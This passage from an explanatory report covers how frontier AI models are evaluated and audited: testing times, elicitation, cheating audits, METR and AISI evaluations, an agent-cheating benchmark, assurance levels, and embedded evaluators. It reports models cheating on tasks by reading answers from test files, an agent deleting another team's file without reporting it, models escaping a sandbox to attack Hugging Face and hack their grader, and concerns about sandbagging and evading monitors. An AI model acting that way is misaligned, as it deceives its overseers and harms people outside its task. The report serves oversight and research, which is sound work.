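| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
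| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI | 4 days | AISI's technical report |

All of these fall short of the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most systemic risks. They may not be typical, because many developers don't publish a testing time. The figures also measure slightly different things. An evaluator who gets access a week before launch has less than a week to test, because someone has to write up the results in time for the system card.

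According to AISI's guide, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard evaluation, with hand-made prompts and some attacks by experts, takes one to two weeks. Full expert testing can take several weeks, as can a study of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than without it. Three working days therefore rule out any new study with human participants and leave little time to investigate an odd result.

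An outside test may also end without a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. For readers who noticed this in the system card, it was more useful than a weakly supported assurance of safety would have been.

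Preparation can make up for some of the lost time. AISI needed only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra because it had spent the previous five months building the test. It ran the model twelve times, and the median run took 15.4 hours, so several runs must have overlapped. An evaluator can prepare this way only for dangers it has already thought of.

### Checking that it is the right model

Developers often keep improving a model after handing over a checkpoint. In April 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, luck alone would put the later checkpoint this far ahead almost one time in five. But the later checkpoint was also the one that beat Cooling Tower, which makes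 a real improvement more likely.

The tested model may have differed from the released one if there is a gap between the dates of testing and release, or if the report refers to "an early snapshot" without describing what changed afterwards. The evaluator can ask the developer to state in writing how the two versions differ, and can repeat a few of its tasks on the public version after launch. Repeating tasks works well for harmless ones, but safeguards may block the dangerous ones.

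### Choosing tasks

The tasks should resemble the harm closely enough for the results to be evidence about the real risk. A quiz about dangerous viruses may only measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, AISI suggests using prompts that show the same inexperience, such as ones taken from recorded conversations with real novices. It also warns that a model's scores vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so failure in one area is no evidence of weakness in the others.

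The difficulty of the tasks matters just as much. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm compared this model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware:

| Grade of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Testing only the Elite challenges would have shown no progress, and testing only the easy ones would have shown a more than fourfold improvement. Both models also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty grades don't quite match how hard the challenges are for models. Scores bunched near 0% or 100% are the clearest sign that the tasks were too hard or too easy to separate the models.

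### Getting the model's best performance

The evaluators then try to draw out the model's full capabilities, which is called elicitation. AISI said in its guide that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would.

Plotting a model's score against the computing budget can show whether a test used too little effort. AISI does this for The Last Ones, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A report that gives one score at one budget does not show whether the score was still rising.

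If evaluators refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use to score the model, they partly fit the prompts to those tasks, and the model looks more capable than it is. AISI uses separate sets of tasks for refining prompts and for the final test, which is standard practice in machine learning.

### Scoring

A program can check whether a model found the hidden string in a hacking exercise, but not how the model found it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts, then audited the records of all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models looked up published solutions on the internet, and others read the answer from the test's own files.

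Kouremetis found that telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more when warned. Some of the cheating also moved from web searches to the test's own infrastructure, where an evaluator who had only cut off the internet would have missed it.

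Earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked on 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The two audits used different models, tasks and test environments, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that an evaluator can't assume a low cheating rate because an earlier audit found one. If a report gives a pass rate and doesn't mention that anyone read the transcripts, the rate probably includes some cheating counted as success.

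AISI uses language models for much of the grading of open-ended answers. The models apply criteria written by subject experts, and AISI calibrates their scores against those of human experts. Without this calibration, a high score may only mean that the grading model gives higher scores than the experts would.

### Comment and publication

The developer usually reads a draft before publication and may spot a wrong setting or a passage that would help attackers. But it may also press the evaluator to soften the conclusion. Readers can't see this directly, but they can look for a statement of what the developer asked to remove and whether the removals mattered to the conclusion.

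METR's report on GPT-5 is a reasonable example to follow. When a reader asked about redactions, Sato, who worked on the report at METR, replied publicly that METR had cut details of OpenAI's answers to its questions, some long extracts from GPT-5's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of these cuts affected the conclusions. METR had shared the interim report with OpenAI on August 1, 2025, six days before the launch, which left OpenAI a little time to act on it.

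Once a result is published, people soon repeat it without the test conditions. They cite a score reached with safeguards off as if it described the product, or treat the best run as typical. The evaluator can't control what journalists write, but it can state the conditions in the first paragraph of its report.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR wanted to know whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. It considered three ways this could happen: the model might greatly speed up AI research, copy itself and survive outside its developer's control, or sabotage the work of the people studying it. METR did not assess the model's alignment or other dangers such as persuasion or help with weapons.

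The main measurement was the model's time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks and finds out how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. METR estimated a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 4.5 hours, and considered this far too short for any of the three routes.

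This argument fails if the model was hiding its ability, so METR used another AI model to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, which would otherwise have inflated the score.

METR relied on OpenAI's word for the rest. It sent the company an "assurance checklist", a list of questions about facts that could make the measurements misleading. A model's reasoning, for instance, is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it, and METR couldn't inspect the training. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence, but they were attestations, and METR would probably not have found out if an important one had been false.

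METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by the three routes. It added that further development could pose such a risk, and that developers should ideally carry out this kind of evaluation before or during training. This conclusion is much more useful than a statement that GPT-5 passed an independent safety test, because it specifies the model and the dangers, and readers can see which parts rest on assurances. It is also franker than most developers' summaries. METR was even franker about GPT-4.5 some months earlier, when it said that its reassuring view came mainly from a general understanding of such models and that the test results were merely consistent with that view.

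In its next evaluation for OpenAI, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether the model fitted the historical trend in time horizons, extended the trend by six months, and assessed whether a model at that level would be dangerous. This keeps the conclusion valid for longer, but it assumes that progress stays on trend. METR again relied on specific assurances from OpenAI for many of its checks.

By June 2026, traditional pre-release evaluation was proving inadequate for some questions. OpenAI had reported incidents in which its models tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) asked whether further training was only teaching models to evade monitoring better. METR called this "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because checking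 it requires deep access to internal systems.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The two OpenAI models that AISI tested in late 2026 succeeded. A success requires fewer assurances from the developer than a failure does, because a model that succeeds without cheating has the ability regardless of what the developer says, while one that fails may be hiding its ability or may have had poor tools.

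The test took place on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had built weak points into its earlier networks for models to find, but for this one it followed standard defensive practice, had security experts review the design, and added no deliberate weak points. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

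GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. The median cost was $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one. Twelve successes out of twelve leave room for a true success rate as low as 78%, but that is still very high. The bigger limitation is that all the runs used one network, under these conditions:

| Condition | How it limits the result |
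|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The result concerns what the models can do, and a member of the public would face refusals and filters |
| No security team watched the network or responded | Nobody learned whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access |
| A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended | The result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside |
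| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | The models had less to search, but also fewer weak points to find |
| The models had one narrow goal | Reaching it doesn't show that they could cause lasting damage |

The setup error is the most awkward of these. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI's next version will test the two starting points separately. The error doesn't invalidate the result, because real attackers often gain a foothold, for instance by stealing an employee's password.

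Other conditions also made the test harder. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models had no internet access and nobody to guide them, and that AISI didn't measure how much better they would do with a skilled human or a larger budget. AISI therefore describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

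OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its Preparedness Framework, in the system card of November 17. A model qualifies for this tier if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

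AISI says its result supports the rating, particularly on the second test. That is fair, although "from start to finish" is a generous description for a model that began with a foothold. The result can't support the rating on the first test, which concerns many real systems, and Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge is a reason for caution there. The agreement is still useful evidence because the two bodies had different interests and methods. A developer has little to gain from overstating the danger of its own product, unless it hopes to advertise the model's power, and AISI's result makes that explanation less plausible.

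GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and the median was about three times as long, but much of the coverage led with the five-hour figure. Some reports compared it with the five months AISI had spent on the network, implying that the model had outpaced human experts. As Thesis9 notes, this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it. AISI hadn't timed human attackers on the network, so nobody knows how long they would take.

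### The same test for many companies

METR and AISI each studied one company's models, and their results can't be compared with those for a rival's models unless those models take the same test. The security startup Gray Swan compares models from different companies in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Gray Swan writes its own safety tests, runs new models on them and publishes the results. At the start of December, the tracker covered 17 benchmarks and had reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

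*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the benchmarks, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

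| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This table could not have been compiled from system cards, because each developer chooses its own tests and its own definition of cheating. The large gaps are useful to a business choosing between two of these models for unsupervised work, which has good reason to worry about one that cheats in half of its runs. A company's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat, since Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small gaps are much less informative, and the difference of 0.3 percentage points between OpenAI's two models could come from very few runs.

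An average over 25 scenarios also hides how the cheating is spread. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first has a specific flaw that a developer might fix and a customer might avoid, while the second could cheat in any scenario. The score doesn't reflect the damage done either, because tampering with a test and deleting a colleague's work each count as one run with cheating.

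Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so the rates don't show how often an agent would cheat in a particular company's work. A developer could also lower its model's rate by training it on similar scenarios, or the model might behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Keeping the questions private makes such training harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are realistic or whether the graders counted a reasonable shortcut as cheating. A company that plans to rely on an agent could write a few scenarios from its own work and run them on the models it is considering.

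## How a developer's risk assessment is audited and reported

A developer can do well on all of these tests while running a riskier model that no outsider has seen. It can also protect its public product but leave the same model's weights poorly guarded on its own servers. An auditor checking a claim about the developer's overall risk, such as the "low" ratings in Anthropic's risk reports, therefore has to examine the company as well as its models.

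### Why auditors look at the whole company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is true of the part an auditor examined but not of the company as a whole. Developers run many versions of a model, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and an auditor may examine only the safest one. A finding can also go out of date, even for the same model, if an engineer relaxes a filter or adds a tool. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may still help with it when it works as an agent over many steps.

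Weak information security can undo all the other safeguards, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen, and Brundage and colleagues think there have probably been many more cases.

A developer can miss faults in its own safeguards. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety filters. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Capability tests would not have found the gap, since evaluators usually run them with the filters off.

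Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance alongside the models and their safeguards. Records of how a company used its chips can reveal an undisclosed training run or internal deployment. Governance includes who approves a release, who can overrule them, and what happens after an incident. Examining it also helps an auditor judge the other evidence, because a safety document is less convincing if its writer was under pressure to approve a launch.

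### The four AI Assurance Levels

Deeper audits cost more, and readers need to know how deep an audit went. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this depth. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Scope and access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system; queries to several versions, with filters on and off; written statements and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
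| AAL-2, moderate | Months | One or more systems and the company's practices; grey-box access; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All company activities; white-box access to every model; training data; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several teams | Several million dollars a year |

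At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a policy and the documents meant to implement it, but it can't detect intentional concealment.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the tested model is the one the company deploys. This can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas the auditor samples. The auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so a sophisticated fraud or a secret training run would probably go undetected.

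At AAL-3, the auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and may examine anything. The auditor is likely to detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. A company could still deceive the auditor if it compromised the monitoring equipment or if several parties colluded.

At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that the US and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. The methods include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Even fairly small secret training runs should be detectable, although a completely new method of evasion might work.

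Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that in the past year have built a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

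Financial auditing has two main levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. For limited assurance, an accountant mostly asks questions and analyses figures, then reports having found nothing to suggest that the statement is wrong. Reasonable assurance, the standard for a listed company's annual accounts, requires enough evidence for the auditor to state positively that the accounts are fair.

AAL-1 is close to limited assurance, because its typical conclusion is that the auditor found no evidence of a problem. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions wouldn't call AAL-1 an audit. AAL-2 uses some of the methods of reasonable assurance, such as sampling records, but gives less confidence. An accountant giving reasonable assurance, as in an audit of a listed company's accounts, has to look for material fraud as well as honest mistakes, but an AAL-2 auditor largely assumes there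 is no fraud.

### Objections to auditing AI companies

For a leading developer, audit fees are probably a smaller burden than the staff time, delays and risk of leaks. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost about a tenth of what IBM spent on its small Granite 3 8B model. If only some companies pay for audits, careless rivals gain an advantage. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies can match the audit level to the stakes and automate some of the work. They want governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, and they expect insurers to add pressure. They admit that this won't reach every company, since some frontier developers don't sell to governments or don't release products.

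Too few people can do these audits, and no single background covers all the skills they require. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract the specialist parts. They also suggest accrediting auditors at several levels and training academics, who already have many of the technical skills. Training academics could add auditors fairly quickly at AAL-1, but a multiyear AAL-3 audit needs experienced staff and is too much work to fit around a university job.

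The lack of standards is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria for auditing frontier AI are both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Rigid criteria would encourage box-ticking and soon go out of date, while loose ones would let companies shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change, under an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of listed American companies. Until such standards exist, auditors can use regulations, industry practice and the company's own commitments, although relying on commitments again favours companies that keep theirs vague.

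Audits can also create false confidence. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and the public still tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. Brundage and colleagues' main remedy is to state the assurance level in every report. This will help professional readers more than the public, who will mostly hear that the company passed. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. However, they are candid about the limits of the lower assurance levels.

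### Auditing one claim

Suppose a developer claims that "every release passed the required safety review", and that it made 20 releases during the year. The auditor first has to settle what these words mean. "Release" might include internal deployments, versions for single customers, or major changes to the filters. What was "required" depends on the policy in force on each release date, which the company may have revised. Reviewers might also have "passed" a model on conditions that nobody later met.

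An audit at AAL-2 would draw on evidence like this:

| Evidence | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Every version of the review policy, with dates | Rules that changed shortly before a release that would have broken them |
| Deployment logs and computing records | Releases missing from the company's list |
| Checklists, decision records and the system's own timestamps | Reviews that staff finished or approved after the launch |
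| Incident reports and approved exceptions | Problems the reviewers knew about, and who accepted them |
| Separate interviews with reviewers, engineers and product managers | What happens when a review is late, and whether anyone has been overruled |
| Repeats of some of the tests that the reviews relied on | Results that the auditor can't reproduce |
| A comparison of outputs from the reviewed and deployed models | Changes to the model after the review |

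The list of releases should come from the deployment logs, because a list compiled by the safety team may leave out releases that never reached the team.

Now suppose that 2 of the 20 releases skipped the review, and the auditor checks 10 at random. The chance that one particular skipped release is among the 10 unchecked ones is 10/20. If it is, 9 unchecked places remain among the other 19 releases, so the chance that the second skipped release is also unchecked is 9/19:

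P(both missed) = 10/20 × 9/19 ≈ 0.24

The auditor has a 24% chance of missing both skipped reviews and a 53% chance of finding exactly one, which the auditor might mistake for an isolated lapse. The table gives the chance of finding no skipped reviews for samples of different sizes.

| Releases checked | One skipped | Two skipped | Four skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 75% | 55% | 28% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 24% | 4% |
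| 15 of 20 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling is good at finding widespread failures, but it is poorly suited to confirming a claim about "every" release. With only 20 releases, the auditor should check the basic records of all of them and do the more demanding work, such as repeating tests, on a sample. The sample needn't be entirely random, since releases that were rushed or launched within days of a competitor's deserve closer scrutiny.

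Even a complete check of the records mainly shows that the reviews took place. Repeating the tests gives some evidence of whether the reviews were any good. An AAL-2 auditor would probably not detect records that staff had carefully forged, whereas an AAL-3 auditor would have followed the decisions as they were made.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. The first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials with METR, which agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).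 Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the removed passages had little influence on its conclusions, though Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

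METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also rated the main supporting claims separately:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
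| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits, with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

METR's main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the evidence of good behaviour. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, since the company relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

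The process changed some of the arguments. METR only "mostly" agreed with the claim about training in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic assumed that misaligned goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. After Anthropic revised the draft, METR dropped this objection and raised its rating. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in the other experiments.

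The next review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

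METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available in Anthropic's employee survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. Five employees at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

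METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's months of public use. If it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Evidence from public use isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, so METR's agreement supports the rating much more than it supports the way Anthropic reached it.

METR wrote two versions of this review. In the original, METR treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. In the updated version, it assumes Anthropic will correct the error and finds no problem with how the company presented its evidence. METR (2026) recommends the original. This is sensible because someone who read only the updated ratings could think Anthropic had presented the survey accurately from the start.

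The reviews have varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Two weeks later METR published the results of a much deeper investigation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the performance of internal models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. In May, METR had objected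 that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced the researchers.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. Her statement drew on the October investigation, so it doesn't contradict the review of the July models.

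Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and could tell readers that important evidence was missing. This investigation came closer to AAL-2 in access and duration than the earlier reviews did, although it covered only one kind of risk.

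In March, May and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating but disputed part of the argument for it. These objections are the most useful part of the reviews, and readers who check only whether METR agreed will miss them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of a risk report starts from what the developer chose to write. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would also assess companies as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), came out on May 19, 2026, and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16.

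METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might intentionally cause harm. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning, and see unpublished information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR then organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

Each company received a private report. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, explains that the companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. They also had no right to approve publication of the industry report, whereas Anthropic had that right for some of the reviews above.

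METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-generated summary, lists 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour among the evidence and says 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. It also notes that METR left out indirect ways AI might undermine human control.

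No single developer could have produced this comparison, because none can inspect its rivals' internal models. But METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The companies controlled the release of their own evidence, and the assessment covered a single month. A customer or regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest safeguards also learns little from a conclusion about all four together.

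### The audit report and its opinion

Brundage and colleagues list what an auditor should put in a report. Applied to the claim about safety reviews, the parts would look like this:

- **Scope:** the 20 public releases of the year, what the auditor left out, and whether the reason was cost, irrelevance or a refusal of access
- **Assurance level:** AAL-2, with a warning that the auditor did not try to rule out deliberate deception
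- **Conclusion:** whether the claim is true, with any reservations
- **Reasoning:** how the evidence led to the conclusion, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps
- **Recommendations:** for example, that the deployment system should block any release without a completed review
- **Documentation:** the records, interviews and tests behind the findings, as far as confidentiality allows

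The conclusion should also specify when it expires. A finding about how a company approved releases loses its value if the company replaces that procedure the following month.

AI auditors have no standard wording for conclusions. Financial auditors use four forms of opinion, and these would suit many claims about AI companies:

| Opinion | What it means | Example for the safety reviews |
|---|---|---|
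| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and found no material error | All 20 releases passed the review before launch |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a specific, limited problem or gap in the evidence | Every release passed except one customer's version, which skipped the review |
| Adverse | The errors are so serious and widespread that the claim is misleading as a whole | Nine releases skipped the review |
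| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence to give an opinion | The company withheld its decision records |

When a company refuses access, a financial auditor normally gives a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, because an adverse opinion requires evidence that the claim is wrong. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences from a refusal that the company can't justify. This tougher rule would stop companies from refusing access to get a disclaimer instead of an unfavorable finding. It would need a fair way to settle disputes over whether a refusal is justified, because some refusals protect real security secrets.

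The four forms of opinion don't fit every case. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. A single opinion would have left out one of those two judgments, which is a good reason to rate the truth of a claim and the quality of the argument separately, as METR does.

Even an unqualified opinion can mislead if the audit's scope is narrow. Suppose the developer also made 12 internal deployments that year, 5 of which skipped the review, but asks the auditor to examine only its public releases. The auditor checks all 20, finds that every one passed, and correctly gives an unqualified opinion. The developer then announces that an independent auditor has confirmed its safety reviews, although 5 of its 32 launches never had one. Those five may also have been the riskiest, since internal agents often have wider permissions than public products.

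The auditor can make this harder by stating the exclusion in the opinion itself: "every public release passed the required review; we did not examine internal deployments". Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish its own summary of the audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An auditor shouldn't sign that statement if the summary omits the exclusion.

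## Evaluators who work inside the developer

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with what Anthropic had chosen to write. On September 12, 2026, the company's head conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this is a problem (Amodei, 2026). He mainly argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, but he also noted that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages and that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), who grades AI companies' documentation every week, wrote in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that this admission helped her argument more than anything she had published that year.

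As a first step, Amodei wanted companies to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The same day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems, as reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Why tests of the finished model came too late

Both men were responding partly to an incident at OpenAI earlier that year. IT Brief New Zealand reported that several OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Ball's summary of Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

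*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues mainly that an outside evaluator who receives the final checkpoint shortly before release is too late to catch behaviour that arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by corrupting its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company operates, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. Evaluation awareness adds to the problem.

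Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had already made a more technical case in July. The paper is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and researchers can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other circumstances. A half-trained model may not meet both conditions yet. It might reason openly about gaming its training until further training hides the reasoning but leaves the goal. Apollo Research is very uncertain how often scheming would be easier to detect partway through training, but considers it likely enough to justify looking.

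The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that late tests can miss serious problems. It is weaker evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented this one, because OpenAI's own employees had as much access as they wanted and the models still escaped. Outsiders might still help, because they would be looking for different problems. Apollo Research thinks that alignment teams inside companies are rushed and look mainly for faults that make the product worse, so they have no commercial reason to investigate a model that hides its goals.

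### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

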